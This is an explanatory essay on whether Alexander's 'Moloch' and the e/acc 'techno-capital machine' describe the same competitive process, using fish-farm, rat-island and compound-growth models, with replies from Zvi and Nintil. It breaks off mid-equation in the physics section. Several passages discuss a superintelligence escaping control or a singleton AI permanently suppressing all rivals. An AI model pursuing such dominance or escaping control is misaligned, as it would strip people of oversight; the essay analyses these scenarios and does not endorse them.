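# Moloch and the Techno-Capital Machine: Two Opposed Judgments of Competition

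## Moloch and the techno-capital machine as two names for competition

Moloch and the techno-capital machine are two names for competition that nobody directs. Writers in the rationalist community, an online group interested in clear reasoning and the dangers of artificial intelligence, use "Moloch" for competition that forces everyone to give up whatever does not help them win. Effective accelerationists use "techno-capital machine" for markets and technology feeding each other's growth. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that began in 2022, and its members want this growth to go faster, with nobody steering it from above.

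Many people who follow both camps think Moloch and the techno-capital machine are images of the same process. On this view, rationalists and accelerationists describe it in nearly the same way, but rationalists are horrified by it and accelerationists are delighted. Whether that is right depends on what each side believes about competition, so it helps to start with the few ideas both sides take for granted.

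### Selection and fitness

Selection happens whenever the members of a population differ, their offspring or copies inherit the differences, and some kinds leave more copies than others. The faster-copying kinds then make up a growing share of the population. In this debate, fitness means how fast a kind grows or copies itself relative to its rivals.

Suppose one bacterium in a hundred belongs to a new strain that grows by 10 percent per generation, and the rest belong to an old strain that grows by 5 percent. Each generation multiplies the ratio of new to old by 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048. After about 99 generations the two strains are equal in number, and after another 99 the new strain outnumbers the old by 99 to 1. The old strain has not become any worse at growing. But if food is short and the total population can't rise, the same change in the ratio makes the old strain shrink and eventually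 die out.

Biologists and economists write this as the replicator equation, $\dot{x}_i = x_i(f_i - \bar{f})$, where $x_i$ is the share of type $i$, $f_i$ its fitness and $\bar{f}$ the average fitness of the population. A type gains share exactly when its fitness is above the average. As fitter types spread, the average rises, so a type that was gaining share can start losing it without changing.

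Selection can act on firms even though they don't have offspring, because they grow, go bankrupt and imitate one another. A bakery that finds a cheaper way to make bread takes customers from its neighbours and opens branches, and the neighbours copy the method or close. The parallel with biological selection is inexact in two ways. A firm can change its practices while it exists, which a bacterium mostly can't, so selection among firms works on practices as much as on the firms themselves. A firm also usually becomes fit by selling people something they want, and much of the optimism about markets rests on this difference.

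Calling something fit does not mean it is good. A tumour cell, for example, is fitter than the healthy cells around it for as long as the patient lives.

### Coordination failure

A coordination failure is a situation in which everyone would prefer another outcome but nobody can bring it about alone. Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) gives the example of a thousand identical fish farms that share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if none of them filter their waste, they all earn nothing. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700.

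If one farmer turns his filter off, he saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, a gain of $299 no matter how many others have already done it. Each of the other 999 farms loses $1. As long as fewer than 300 farms have switched off, the polluters earn more than the $700 they would get if every filter were running. Once 400 have switched off, the polluters earn $600 and the farms with filters earn $300. Alexander points out that a voluntary pact does not solve the problem, because each farmer does best when everyone else signs and he does not.

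In another of his examples, a country has a rule that every citizen must give himself electric shocks for eight hours a day, and a second rule that all citizens must kill anyone who disobeys, speaks out or fails to enforce the rules. Everyone hates the rules but obeys them out of fear of the others. Nobody gains by disobeying alone, but if the whole country could agree to stop on the same morning, the agreement would hold without any policing. On the lake, an agreement starts to break down the day after the farmers sign it. So some coordination failures need only a shared signal, while others need someone who can punish cheats, which takes a lot more resources.

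The lake also shows how coordination failure and selection combine. Once more than 700 farms have switched off their filters, a farm that keeps its filter running loses money every month. Even a principled owner eventually sells up, perhaps to a neighbour without a filter. After a few years there may be no conscientious farmers left, even if most were conscientious at the start. This is a multipolar trap, in which each competitor gains by giving something up, and all end up worse off because all do so.

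### Where the two images come from

According to Language Log's *Moloch's bargain*, an October 2025 post on the history of the name, Moloch appears in the Hebrew Bible as an Ammonite god whose worshippers sacrificed children, and the American poet Allen Ginsberg took him from Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*. In the second part of Ginsberg's "Howl" (1955), the name occurs 39 times, amid banks, armies, factories and skyscrapers. Many commentators take Ginsberg's Moloch to stand for capitalism. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who published "Meditations on Moloch" on his blog in July 2014, thinks that capitalism is a big part of it but that the fit isn't quite right. He reads the poem as an answer to a puzzle: if everyone hates the current system, who keeps it going? He finds the answer "a demon did it" useful because it is so plainly false that it shows how little the system resembles an agent.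 He then argues that unchecked competition leads everyone to sacrifice every value they can trade for an advantage.

The parody *Meditations on Mot* shows a weakness in the image of Moloch. One character in the dialogue blames a god called Mot for the lack of miles-high skyscrapers and eternal youth. The other replies that no unified force is holding technology back, because lacking advanced technology is the default state. One could make the same complaint about Moloch. Failing to coordinate may also be the default, and using one name for arms races, sweatshops and polluted lakes may make many separate problems, some much worse than others, look like a single enemy.

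In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) credits the term "techno-capital machine" to Nick Land, an English philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Andreessen uses it for the combination of technology and markets. In his account, prices fall, buyers spend the money they have left over on new things, entrepreneurs hire people and build machines to supply those things, and the cycle continues upward. He writes that the machine also "makes natural selection work for us in the realm of ideas."

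The movement that took up the image is a little older than the manifesto. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates its launch to a May 2022 tweet by an account named Beff Jezos, and *Forbes* later identified the man behind the account as Guillaume Verdon. The movement's name, e/acc, is a jab at effective altruism, which aims to do the most good possible and worries a great deal about AI. Studio Dirt dates the first of e/acc's canonical texts, published on Substack, to July 2022. In one of these texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the founders start from thermodynamics and work up to the economy. They argue that states and corporations are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, that capitalism tends to assign resources to those that are useful to civilization as a whole, and that capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence. A footnote credits Land with emphasising that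 idea earlier.

Alexander had also been reading Land. An early version of his essay opened with a list of his reading for that month: *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machines that outthink people, Ginsberg's poem, and Land's "On Gnon." A later version drops the list. Gnon is a name from neoreaction, an anti-democratic current of online political thought, for reality as a force that punishes whatever is unfit. In *Rationalist Gods*, niplav quotes Land's 2013 definition, that Gnon "is no less than reality." So the best-known rationalist essay on competition grew partly out of reading Land, whom the e/acc founders cite as a forerunner. Sobchak reports in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* that Andreessen lists Land as a "patron saint."

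Land's influence on both Alexander and Andreessen helps explain why the two images look so alike. It is weak evidence that they give the same description, though, because the two writers could easily have taken different things from him. Andreessen wrote that the machine "serves us," which nobody would write about Moloch.

### Same description, opposite verdict

The popular version of the claim is clearest in reports about Land's admirers. Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a profile of Land, reports that he expects digital superintelligence to kill everyone, and that his followers in San Francisco ask whether one might work to bring it on as fast as possible instead of trying to stop it. They accept his prediction but draw the opposite practical conclusion from people who want to prevent superintelligence.

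The American philosopher Charles L. Stevenson, writing in the 1930s and 1940s, drew a distinction that helps with cases like this. People disagree in belief when they differ over the facts, and in attitude when they differ over what to favour. Suppose two neighbours quarrel over a supermarket chain's plan to open a branch at the edge of their village. She supports it because she thinks the village shops will survive, and he opposes it because he thinks they will close within two years. This is a disagreement in belief, and if both want the shops to stay, figures from similar villages might well end the quarrel. But suppose they both expect the shops to close and food to get cheaper, and she cares more about cheap food while he cares more about having a butcher who knows his name. This is a disagreement in attitude, and the figures won't settle it because the neighbours already agree on what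 will happen.

Most real quarrels mix the two. Stevenson thought attitudes often rest on beliefs, so changing someone's mind about the facts can change what he favours, but he did not think it always would. The only way to find out how much of a quarrel would remain if people agreed on the facts is to examine that quarrel.

There are good reasons to doubt that rationalists and accelerationists agree in belief and disagree only in attitude, as "same description, opposite verdict" implies. If they did, there would be little point in either side collecting evidence about competition to show to the other. Carlsmith, a philosopher whose essays deal with AI and the wish for control, compares Alexander's Moloch with the techno-capital machine and notes that accelerationists differ among themselves. Many think only that growth is usually good and that nobody has convinced them of the danger, or that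 the machine will lead to a great deal of conscious flourishing without wiping people out. Others give it their allegiance wherever it goes, though Carlsmith's impression is that very few besides Land would go so far. The milder group disagrees with Alexander about what will happen.

Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* goes further, placing accelerationism and effective altruism about an inch apart on a five-foot map of ideologies. It says their most significant difference is how dangerous they think artificial general intelligence would be. That would reverse the popular claim, since the two would share the same hopes and disagree about the probability of harm. Effective altruists overlap heavily with the rationalists but are a distinct group, and e/acc's founders are hard to place on such a map. The New Atlantis reports that they have repeatedly said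 they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, yet their *Notes* also describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process."

It is better to split the claim about competition into four questions, because the two camps could agree on some of them and disagree on others.

1. Does competition consume other values? Alexander thinks that it does unless something holds it back. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* is a reply from a critic who thinks that this gloom depends on people being 100 percent selfish, and that at 95 percent niceness can win. This is a question of fact, about how incentives and selection work.

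2. Does competition go on serving people? Andreessen is sure that it does and always will, since human wants are endless and there will always be work in meeting them. Alexander thinks that markets look after people only while firms need them as workers and customers, which may stop being true when machines can do the work. This too is a question of fact, but about a future for which the past may be a poor guide.

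3. Would the winners matter morally? The e/acc founders have no particular attachment to biological bodies, and they expect unconscious intelligences to lose out to conscious ones. Alexander fears that consciousness could be the last thing that competitors throw away. Whether the winners would have experiences is a matter of belief. Whether a conscious successor to humanity would make up for the loss of humanity is largely a matter of attitude.

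4. Can anyone steer competition at an acceptable price? The e/acc founders think that control from the top fails because no centre can know enough about a chaotic system. Alexander concedes that a central authority strong enough to end all multipolar traps might turn out to be a Stalin, and he still ends up wanting one, so long as it holds human values. Two people could agree exactly on the odds of each disaster and still choose differently, because one of them minds tyranny more.

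## The case that competition sacrifices every other value

In "Meditations on Moloch," Alexander argues that sufficiently intense competition eventually removes everything people value except what helps someone win, and that only one kind of remedy would stop this for good. He starts with a rule about individual competitive traps, asks what has limited their damage so far, and then argues that technology is eroding those limits.

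### The rule behind the traps

The fish farms on the shared lake are a small example of the rule. If *k* farms have switched off their filters, a farm without a filter earns 1,000 − *k* dollars a month, and a farm with one earns 700 − *k*.

| Farms without a filter | Each of them earns | Each farm with a filter earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

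Polluters stay $300 ahead of those who still run filters, so they look successful throughout. Once the last filter is switched off, that advantage disappears and the water is no longer clean.

Alexander thinks all multipolar traps work the same way. Competitors who refuse to sacrifice a value for an advantage die out, and once everyone left has sacrificed it, their relative positions are about what they were before. Then someone finds another value to give up. He expects this to continue until competitors have nothing left to trade for an advantage.

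His clearest example of a value dying out is an imaginary island of artistic rats. The first arrivals have plenty to eat, and they compose great works. After a few generations the population reaches ten thousand, the most the island can feed, and some of each new generation starve. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. In the end no rat composes anything, and any sect that revived art would be extinct within a few generations. Sects that limit themselves to two offspring per couple die out too, as do sects that ration nuts when the stores run low. Even rats that only warn the others about the nuts are at a disadvantage, because rivals can spend that time eating.

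Alexander applies the same reasoning to firms, and so denies that his complaint is about greed. The owner of a clothing factory might like to pay his workers more, and so might most of his rivals. But if he alone raises wages, he has to raise prices too, and customers leave him for cheaper clothes. In a highly competitive industry, even a kind owner therefore has to act as a greedy one would or go out of business.

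He thinks some bad systems are less harsh than this. He lists ten traps like the rats', then four milder cases in education, science, corporate welfare and the United States Congress. Nobody starves in these because something keeps competition from reaching full strength, but waste persists because no individual gains by ending it. For example, a scientist who adopts stricter statistics on her own gets fewer striking results than her colleagues, so she waits for everyone else to go first.

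### What has held the traps back

People still write music and pay for other people's hospitals, so something must have restrained competition. Alexander names four restraints, but he considers three of them bad reasons for hope because nobody designed them to protect anything and they could lapse.

One is spare resources. Food is scarce on the deep sea floor, but now and then a dead whale sinks to the bottom, and the first animals to reach it have more than they can eat. Then more arrive, the fast breeders multiply, and food becomes scarce again. Alexander thinks people today have a similar temporary surplus. He calls the present "the dream time", a phrase from the economist Robin Hanson, when people can spend their lives on philosophy without losing everything to rivals who don't.

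Physical limits also restrain competition. A slave owner who doesn't let his slaves eat or sleep gets less work out of them. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who argued that ancient masters often paid their slaves wages, or let them buy their freedom, because whipping works badly for tasks that are hard to supervise. Moes thought the brutal system of the American South was probably inefficient. Nintil disputes this, citing the economic historian Robert Fogel, who found that Southern slavery was profitable and efficient. If Fogel is right, physical limits can still allow great cruelty.

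Biology also limits how fast people can multiply. Quiverfull is a movement of Christians who want as many children as possible. Its writers calculate that if they began as 2 percent of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would make up half the population within three generations. The arithmetic is right, since their numbers would quadruple each generation. But according to one of the movement's own articles, 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, only 1.6 of each couple's eight children stay, too few to replace their parents, so the movement shrinks. Alexander finds this only partly reassuring, because the ideas that win people over may be catchy without being true.

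The restraint that matters most in rich countries is that firms need customers and politicians need votes. Alexander imagines a coffee plantation in Ethiopia competing with its neighbours to survive. If the coffee gets too bad, Americans will stop buying it, and if conditions get too bad, Ethiopians will stop working there. The owner therefore has to look after both groups, but only as far as the plantation's survival depends on it. If a pesticide raises the yield but makes the drinkers ill without their knowing the cause, competition doesn't protect them. If a baby boom means that five people want every job, the owner can cut wages. Competition also doesn't stop the plantation from destroying the habitat of a rare bird that neither the workers nor the drinkers care about.

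Nintil thinks these breaks tend to be temporary, because a laboratory or a government eventually finds the pesticide and the coffee drinkers sue. That is plausible if the pesticide makes people sick within weeks, but less so if it causes cancer thirty years later, by which time the plantation may have been sold.

Alexander trusts only the fourth restraint, coordination, by which he means an agreement and a way to enforce it. Governments coordinate through laws and police, schools through rules against cheating, and pupils by shunning cheats. But the people who run these institutions compete with one another for jobs and status, so the institutions fall into traps of their own.

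### What technology does to the restraints

A trap can begin only when someone can give something up for an advantage, and Alexander points out that new technology largely consists of new opportunities to do so. Before steam engines, for example, nobody could gain by filling the air with coal smoke. He then goes through the restraints again and argues that technology weakens each of them.

Drugs that replace sleep and devices that track runaways would raise the limit on how hard an owner can work a slave. Robots could let firms do without human workers and customers, and markets might then no longer serve people at all. Better propaganda could let politicians win votes without governing well. The Internet makes coordination easier, but untraceable and unstoppable ways of selling things make it harder. Coordination works only if the people who want it have more force than the people who don't,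 and that would no longer be true if a machine became much more powerful than all of humanity.

The argument about copying is the strongest of these. A woman can have about one baby every nine months, and somebody has to look after it for years. A mind that runs on a computer could copy itself as fast as it could find hardware. If it doubled once a day, one mind would become more than a billion in 30 days. No plausible growth in resources could keep up with that, so unless somebody stops the copying, the minds that copy themselves most eagerly will fill all the hardware, and everyone will be in the same position as the rats on the island. Copying would therefore remove both spare resources and physical limits as restraints on competition.

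The argument about propaganda is weaker. Nintil answers that beliefs drift towards the truth in the long run, citing the decline of religion in rich countries and the collapse of communism despite a superpower's backing. Two examples aren't enough to establish a general rule, and some false ideas have lasted for centuries, but Alexander offers no measurements either.

Alexander sees two ways for the process to end. In one, a superintelligence uses up everything else in pursuit of some arbitrary goal, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky fears. In the other, emulated human minds that can edit themselves compete until they have edited out whatever slows them down, possibly including consciousness. Alexander takes the second scenario from Hanson, who does not consider it a nightmare.

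### The Gardener

Alexander calls the opposite of a trap a garden, meaning a place where one authority decides what grows. Some neoreactionary writers wanted to build small walled gardens, well-ordered societies that would keep ruinous competition out. Alexander agrees with much of their diagnosis but thinks the plan fails because the people outside the wall go on competing, and their armies, products and diseases reach the garden sooner or later. Its rulers can then lose, compete too, or spend more and more on defense, which leaves less for anything they wanted to protect.

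So a garden is safe only if nothing lies outside it. Alexander concludes that the only way to save human values is to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values." The Gardener would be a singleton, a single decision-maker strong enough to end competition. He thinks one is within reach because machines smarter than people could design even smarter machines, and the cycle might run so quickly that one machine gets far enough ahead to suppress all rivals permanently. If that machine shares human values, it can protect them.

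The Gardener is an extreme remedy, and the case for it depends on the claim that nothing milder will work. That claim in turn depends on competitors dying out if they refuse to sacrifice their values. If they only do somewhat worse than their rivals, a Gardener may be unnecessary.

### Falling behind and dying out

Suppose two groups of families start out equally rich and own businesses that return 5 percent a year. The thrifty families reinvest everything, so their wealth grows by 5 percent a year. The musical families spend a fifth of their return on concerts, so their wealth grows by 4 percent. After $t$ years the ratio of musical to thrifty wealth is $(1.04/1.05)^t$, which falls by a little under 1 percent a year.

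| Years | Musical families' share of all wealth | Musical wealth (start = 1) | Thrifty wealth (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 28% | 50 | 131 |
| 500 | 0.8% | 330 million | 39 billion |

The musical families' share shrinks until, after 500 years, they barely show up in the statistics. But after the first century they are 50 times richer than at the start and spend 50 times as much on concerts each year. They have kept their values and have more music than ever, though someone looking only at shares would conclude that competition had almost wiped music out.

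Alexander's conclusion follows from the model only with an extra assumption, and either of two would be enough. The first is that resources are fixed. Suppose the families are 10,000 rats on a full island, half of them musical, with the same difference in growth as before. Now only each group's share matters, as it did for the bacteria that were short of food. About 2,800 musical rats are left after 100 generations and 83 after 500, and the expected number after 1,000 is below one.

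Even a fixed supply of resources is dangerous only to those who have to keep competing for it. The rats must find food every day, but a family that owns its house outright can refuse to sell however rich the neighbours become. If the musical families had bought enough land in the first year, and everyone respected their title to it, they could go on giving concerts there indefinitely while their share of the world's wealth fell towards zero.

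The conclusion would also follow if rich families could prey on poorer ones. After 100 years the thrifty families are 2.6 times as rich as the musical ones, and after 500 years they are 120 times as rich. If an attacker needs three times his victim's wealth to win, the musical families are safe for about 115 years. They face the walled garden's problem, because they can pay for better defences only by cutting concerts or growth, and cutting growth widens the gap faster.

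Defenders of Alexander can answer that both conditions will eventually hold. Wealth can't grow by 4 percent a year forever, and the 330-million-fold increase in the table is already hard to imagine on one planet. Minds that copy themselves would reach the limits far sooner. Alexander's example of agriculture also seems to involve predation. Farmers may have lived worse than foragers for a long time, but there were more of them on each piece of land, and they displaced the foragers from most of it. On this view, a growing economy provides only a temporary surplus, like a whale carcass on the sea floor.

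Nintil disagrees about what happens next. Musical rats can survive on a crowded island if they have their own plots and the other rats respect their ownership, and Nintil thinks rules could keep emulated minds from violating others' rights, just as rules restrain people now. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether slow growers will be able to keep their property when surrounded by much stronger fast growers. Liechtenstein has kept its land for centuries beside far stronger neighbours, but the Comanche lost theirs.

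### Slack

This assumes that music slows growth and that competitors notice the slowdown. A competitor can have slack, meaning spare resources to spend on things that do not help it win, only if its rivals are not pressing hard enough to punish it. Economists call a market without slack perfectly competitive. It has many buyers and sellers, identical products, full information and free entry for new firms, so the price falls to the cost of production. Any firm that spends a cent on something unnecessary then makes a loss.

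Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), argues that people who despair over Moloch picture the whole world as a market of this kind. They assume that competitors must make any sacrifice that gains an advantage, so they expect everything to become terrible, probably soon. He then checks Alexander's examples against ordinary life. Poison does not keep turning up in the coffee, and most employers pay more than the minimum wage. Dollar auctions, in which bidders end up paying far more than a dollar for a dollar, have not spread across the Internet. Scientists have started to challenge their colleagues' bad statistics. His next post, *Perfect Competition*, reasons that perfect competition would destroy all value and that the world still contains value, so competition must be imperfect.

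The deduction is sound, but Alexander could accept every step of it, since he says this is an unusually safe time. Some of Zvi's examples also support his case less than they seem to. He notes that the United States complained for years that Europe and Japan spent too little on their armies, which one would not expect of countries in an arms race. But those allies could spend less because the United States was protecting them, and protection by a stronger power is close to what Alexander means by coordination.

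Zvi's better point is that people had plenty of things worth having even before they escaped the Malthusian trap, the condition in which population grows until most people live at subsistence. Alexander's rats stop making art once the island is full, but human peasants lived close to subsistence for thousands of years and still had songs, festivals and carved church doors. So spare resources can't be the whole reason that art has survived. Perhaps it gave people a competitive advantage by holding villages together or attracting spouses. If so, music was never a good example of something that competition removes.

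The population half of the rats' story has also failed so far. Wages fall back to subsistence only if people respond to higher incomes by having more children, and for about two centuries rising incomes have mostly gone with smaller families. Nintil points out that fertility in rich countries is below two children per woman. The reply on Alexander's side is that selection hasn't had time to work, because the few groups that want large families will make up more of each generation if their children stay in the group. The Quiverfull figures show how much this reply depends on the children staying.

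Zvi concedes more to Alexander about the far future. He admits that holding Moloch off one day at a time "won't cut it" against an artificial general intelligence or any other very strong optimizer. So although he rejects Alexander's gloom about the present, he shares most of Alexander's fear about what comes later.

He also makes a bolder claim, which he admits he has not yet justified. He thinks that people mostly give up slack to be seen giving it up, and that doing so is hardly ever efficient. An anecdote that Nintil quotes in another context fits this claim. Peter Thiel, a founder of PayPal, recalled that many people at the company worked 100 hours a week to beat Elon Musk's X.com, and that this was no doubt counterproductive. In March 2000 the two firms agreed to merge instead. If a lot of sacrifice is like this, competition would not force it on anyone, and a firm that sent its staff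 home at six would do better than its rivals. One story about two start-ups doesn't show how common this is.

Slack can even help a competitor win. Suppose an animal can evolve eyes only through a first part that uses energy and does nothing on its own. If competition is so fierce that carriers of this part fall behind by 5 percent per generation, their numbers relative to the rest drop to 0.6 percent of the starting level after 100 generations. If competition is milder and they fall behind by only half a percent, their relative numbers drop to 61 percent, and the mutation that completes the eye has far more time to appear. With no competition, a few animals might acquire eyes by chance, but eyes would not spread. *Studies On Slack* (2020), a later post on Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, concludes that the best results come from somewhere between total competition and none.

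Slack can help a company win in the long run, which corrects the claim in "Meditations on Moloch" that winning always conflicts with every other value. A company that lets its engineers tinker on Fridays may do slightly worse than its rivals each quarter but better over a decade. It has to survive that long, though, so its slack still depends on rivals being too weak or too slow to drive it out of business first.

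### A little kindness, and a court

The lake is a good test of Nintil's claim that niceness can win if people are only 95 percent selfish. Suppose that a 95 percent selfish farmer minds another farm's loss of a dollar as much as losing five cents himself. Switching off his filter gains him $299 and costs 999 other farms $1 each, which bothers him as much as losing about $50, so he switches it off. Kindness would lead him to leave it on only if he valued each dollar lost by others at about 30 cents. Five cents would be enough only if his waste did the same harm to some 6,000 other farms.

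Farmers who did care that much would still earn less than their careless neighbours and eventually sell their farms. If kindness restrains only the farmers who feel it, it is another value that competitors can drop to gain an advantage.

Nintil's solution to the lake problem is a contract in which all thousand farmers promise to filter. It binds nobody unless everybody signs, and a court fines anyone who breaks it. In the voluntary pact that fails in Alexander's story, a farmer could stay out and still enjoy the clean water that the others paid for. Under Nintil's contract, a farmer who stays out earns nothing because there is no contract without him, while signing earns him $700, so even a wholly selfish farmer signs.

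Because the contract needs everyone's signature, any farmer can refuse to sign until the others pay him. If each of them pays him $100 a month, he ends up with $100,600 a month and they get $600 each. Nintil notes that the lake as a whole still yields $700,000 a month, so only the division changes, and would leave the courts to settle who had a right to what. But if ten farmers try the same thing, the group may well never reach an agreement. Requiring only 990 signatures doesn't help either, because the ten farmers outside the contract would earn $990 each and the signers $690, so everyone would hope to be one of the ten.

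Alexander has no reason to reject the contract, since an agreement plus enforcement is what he means by coordination. He and Nintil differ over who must enforce it. Nintil prefers many small institutions that people set up for particular problems, such as courts, associations and common ownership of a lake, and thinks modest concern for others is enough to get people to build them. The missing 5 percent could help here. A farmer who cares a little about his neighbours may not keep his filter on when the others turn theirs off, but he might give up an evening to organise the contract, and once the court enforces it he no longer loses business by running his filter.

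Some problems can be solved without a contract. A scientist can praise colleagues whose methods are a bit stricter than average and criticise those whose methods are laxer. She gives up little by doing this, she can start without waiting for anyone, and if enough others do it, the average standard rises. This works only where reputation matters, and people who buy farmed fish don't usually know which farmers ran their filters.

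Nintil also asks for evidence that races to the bottom happen. It argues that if governments everywhere were cutting taxes and rules to attract business, the whole world would look like Hong Kong by now. Of the studies it cites, one from 2013 finds some sign of such a race in labour regulation, while two older ones find none in air pollution or environmental certification. These findings count against a general law that competition causes races to the bottom, but the studies cover only a few kinds of rule, and all compare places that already had governments able to make rules.

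Nintil also replies that a market is much less blind than evolution. Firms can prepare for a shortage years ahead, whereas evolution would do nothing about an approaching asteroid. That's true, and it is a reason to expect people to notice traps and escape them. But foresight also makes it easier to find things to give up, as when a firm hires a consultant to cut its costs.

The contract depends on a court stronger than any of the farmers. No such court exists above states racing to build weapons, and none would exist above a machine stronger than all the states together. Nintil leaves emulated minds and badly designed superintelligence unsolved. So Zvi and Nintil, who argue quite differently, both leave open the problems that Alexander's case for a Gardener starts from. They have good answers to the claim that Moloch is winning now, but much weaker answers to the forecast that it will win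 later.

### Competition as the source of values

A more basic objection is that it seems odd to treat competition as a threat to human values if those values came from it. Natural selection produced human beings, including their capacity to love their children, enjoy music and feel ashamed of cheating. Children are helpless for years, and parents who loved them left more descendants. Hunters who shared meat had friends to feed them when their own luck ran out. Zvi even says that robust but imperfect competition, evolution included, creates all value, though he again notes that he has yet to justify this.

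But the outcome depends on the kind of competition. Human ancestors lived in small groups, dealt with the same few people all their lives, and were about as strong as one another, so almost everyone needed allies. Selection under other conditions has produced much nastier results. Alexander's example is a wasp that lays its eggs in a paralysed caterpillar, which the young then eat alive. Selection can also remove traits it once produced. Blind cave fish descend from fish with working eyes, which they lost because eyes used energy and were useless in the dark. Minds that copied themselves in an afternoon would have no helpless children and might have little use for friends, so they could lose love for the same reason.

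The history shows that competition can produce good things, but not whether it will continue to. To be confident that it will, we would need a reason to think that competition favours cooperation in general. Alexander himself gave such a reason in a fable he wrote a year after "Meditations on Moloch".

In *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015), the Goddess of Cancer creates life and orders it to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. Her rival, the Goddess of Everything Else, tells the creatures that "even multiplication itself when pursued with devotion will lead to my service," and never tells them to disobey. Single cells join into bodies, which reach new islands and outbreed the cells that stayed in the swamp. Animals form packs and hives, and tribes that unite for trade grow rich. Each time, the Goddess of Cancer sets the new groups against each other, or members against their own group,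 and a larger kind of cooperation follows.

The fish farms can show how this might work. Suppose the single lake were ten ponds of a hundred farms each, and each farm's waste cost every farm in its own pond $10 a month. In a pond where half the farms filter, polluters earn $500 each and filterers $200, so polluting spreads there as before. But each farm earns $700 if everyone in its pond filters, and nothing if no one does. If farmers from rich ponds settle new ponds, and polluters are slow to enter them, filtering can spread even though filterers earn less than polluters in every mixed pond. Cooperators do well when they deal mostly with other cooperators, a pattern biologists call assortment.

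*Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* proposes modeling Alexander's Moloch with evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread or die out according to how well they do against one another. Such a model is useful because it can produce the outcomes of both of Alexander's myths. Moloch wins when cooperators and cheats mix freely, and the Goddess of Everything Else wins when they sort into separate groups.

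Assortment does not help, however, against a harm that reaches everyone. On the original lake, a farmer who chose only conscientious partners would still get the whole lake's waste. The same is true of carbon dioxide and of a superintelligence that escapes control, because nobody can get away from either. Nothing selects for a humanity that cooperates, either. Cells became bodies, and tribes became civilizations, partly because the larger units beat their rivals, but humanity has no rival planet to beat.

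The fable's last step does not come from competition. The Goddess of Everything Else tells human beings that she has spent the ages chipping away at their nature, that their drive to conquer is gone, and that they are free to do everything else. They leave Earth and spread over countless stars. One reader complained that this expansion sounded more like the Goddess of Cancer's programme than her rival's. Another noticed that the story drops the other species halfway through, just as one of them starts to dominate the rest. Both objections concern whether the happy ending could last. Some settlers will presumably spread a little faster than others, perhaps because they spend less time on music, and they will then be in the position of the thrifty families. The musical settlers will be safe as long as there are empty stars or the others leave them alone.

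## The case for celebrating the techno-capital machine

The founders of effective accelerationism agree with Alexander that whatever spreads fastest will eventually fill the stars, but they think this is good news. In July 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon and a co-founder who posts as bayeslord explained why in a list of short points, which became the movement's best-known statement of principles. The argument starts with the heat that atoms give off and ends with advice on how people should live.

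### From heat to capitalism

The argument uses two terms from physics. Free energy is energy that can still do work, such as the energy in sunlight or sugar. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what we can observe of a thing, and it rises when free energy turns into waste heat. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Life began through dissipative adaptation. Matter that receives energy from outside rearranges itself to capture more of it, and so preserves and copies its own pattern. Verdon and bayeslord take this idea from the physicist Jeremy England.
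2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it into entropy.
3. Evolution is a special case, because more copies of an organism use up free energy faster.
4. Intelligence is the same kind of adaptation on a shorter timescale. It lets an organism spot patterns that help it get resources.
5. Consciousness appears once intelligence has enough scale and enough layers.
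6. Many agents together form "meta-organisms" such as firms and states. Capitalism directs resources to the ones that are useful to civilization, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
7. People should help this process along. Verdon and bayeslord call this following the "will of the universe", which they expect to lead to larger and smarter civilizations.

They give no argument for the claim about consciousness, though it matters because they also expect unconscious intelligences to lose out to conscious ones. They do argue for the claim about capitalism, but the argument has a gap. Markets direct resources to firms that make money, and on Alexander's lake those are the farms without filters, so even if markets are a form of intelligence, they don't benefit the lake.

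### What the physics supports

The claim that the universe favours some futures starts from a sound result. Verdon and bayeslord call it the Jarzynski-Crooks theorem, and Gavin Crooks published his part of it in 1999, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*. Imagine filming a billiard ball as it rolls to a stop, and then playing the film backwards. The atoms of the cloth would appear to cooperate to push the ball along. The laws of motion allow this, but nobody ever sees it happen. The Crooks relation gives the odds:

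$$\frac{P(\text{reverse path})}{P(\text{forward path})} = e^{-Q/T}$$

Here $Q$ is the heat that the forward path gives off to its surroundings, and $T$ is the surroundings' temperature, expressed as an energy. If a process gives off heat equal to ten times $T$, its reverse is about 22,000 times less likely. A billiard ball that starts at two metres a second gives off more than 80 billion billion times $T$ by the time it stops.

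The relation compares a path with its own reverse. *Fluctuation Theorems* (2007) presents it as a measure of how irreversible behaviour arises from reversible equations. Saying that "the universe favors" one future over another requires ranking two different futures, which the relation doesn't do. England tried to get from the relation to such a ranking in two steps.

First, England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, worked out how much heat a thing must give off in order to copy itself. He compared all the microscopic arrangements that a biologist would call one bacterium with all those she would call two, and derived

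$$\frac{\langle Q\rangle}{T} + \Delta S \;\geq\; -\ln P(\text{undoing})$$

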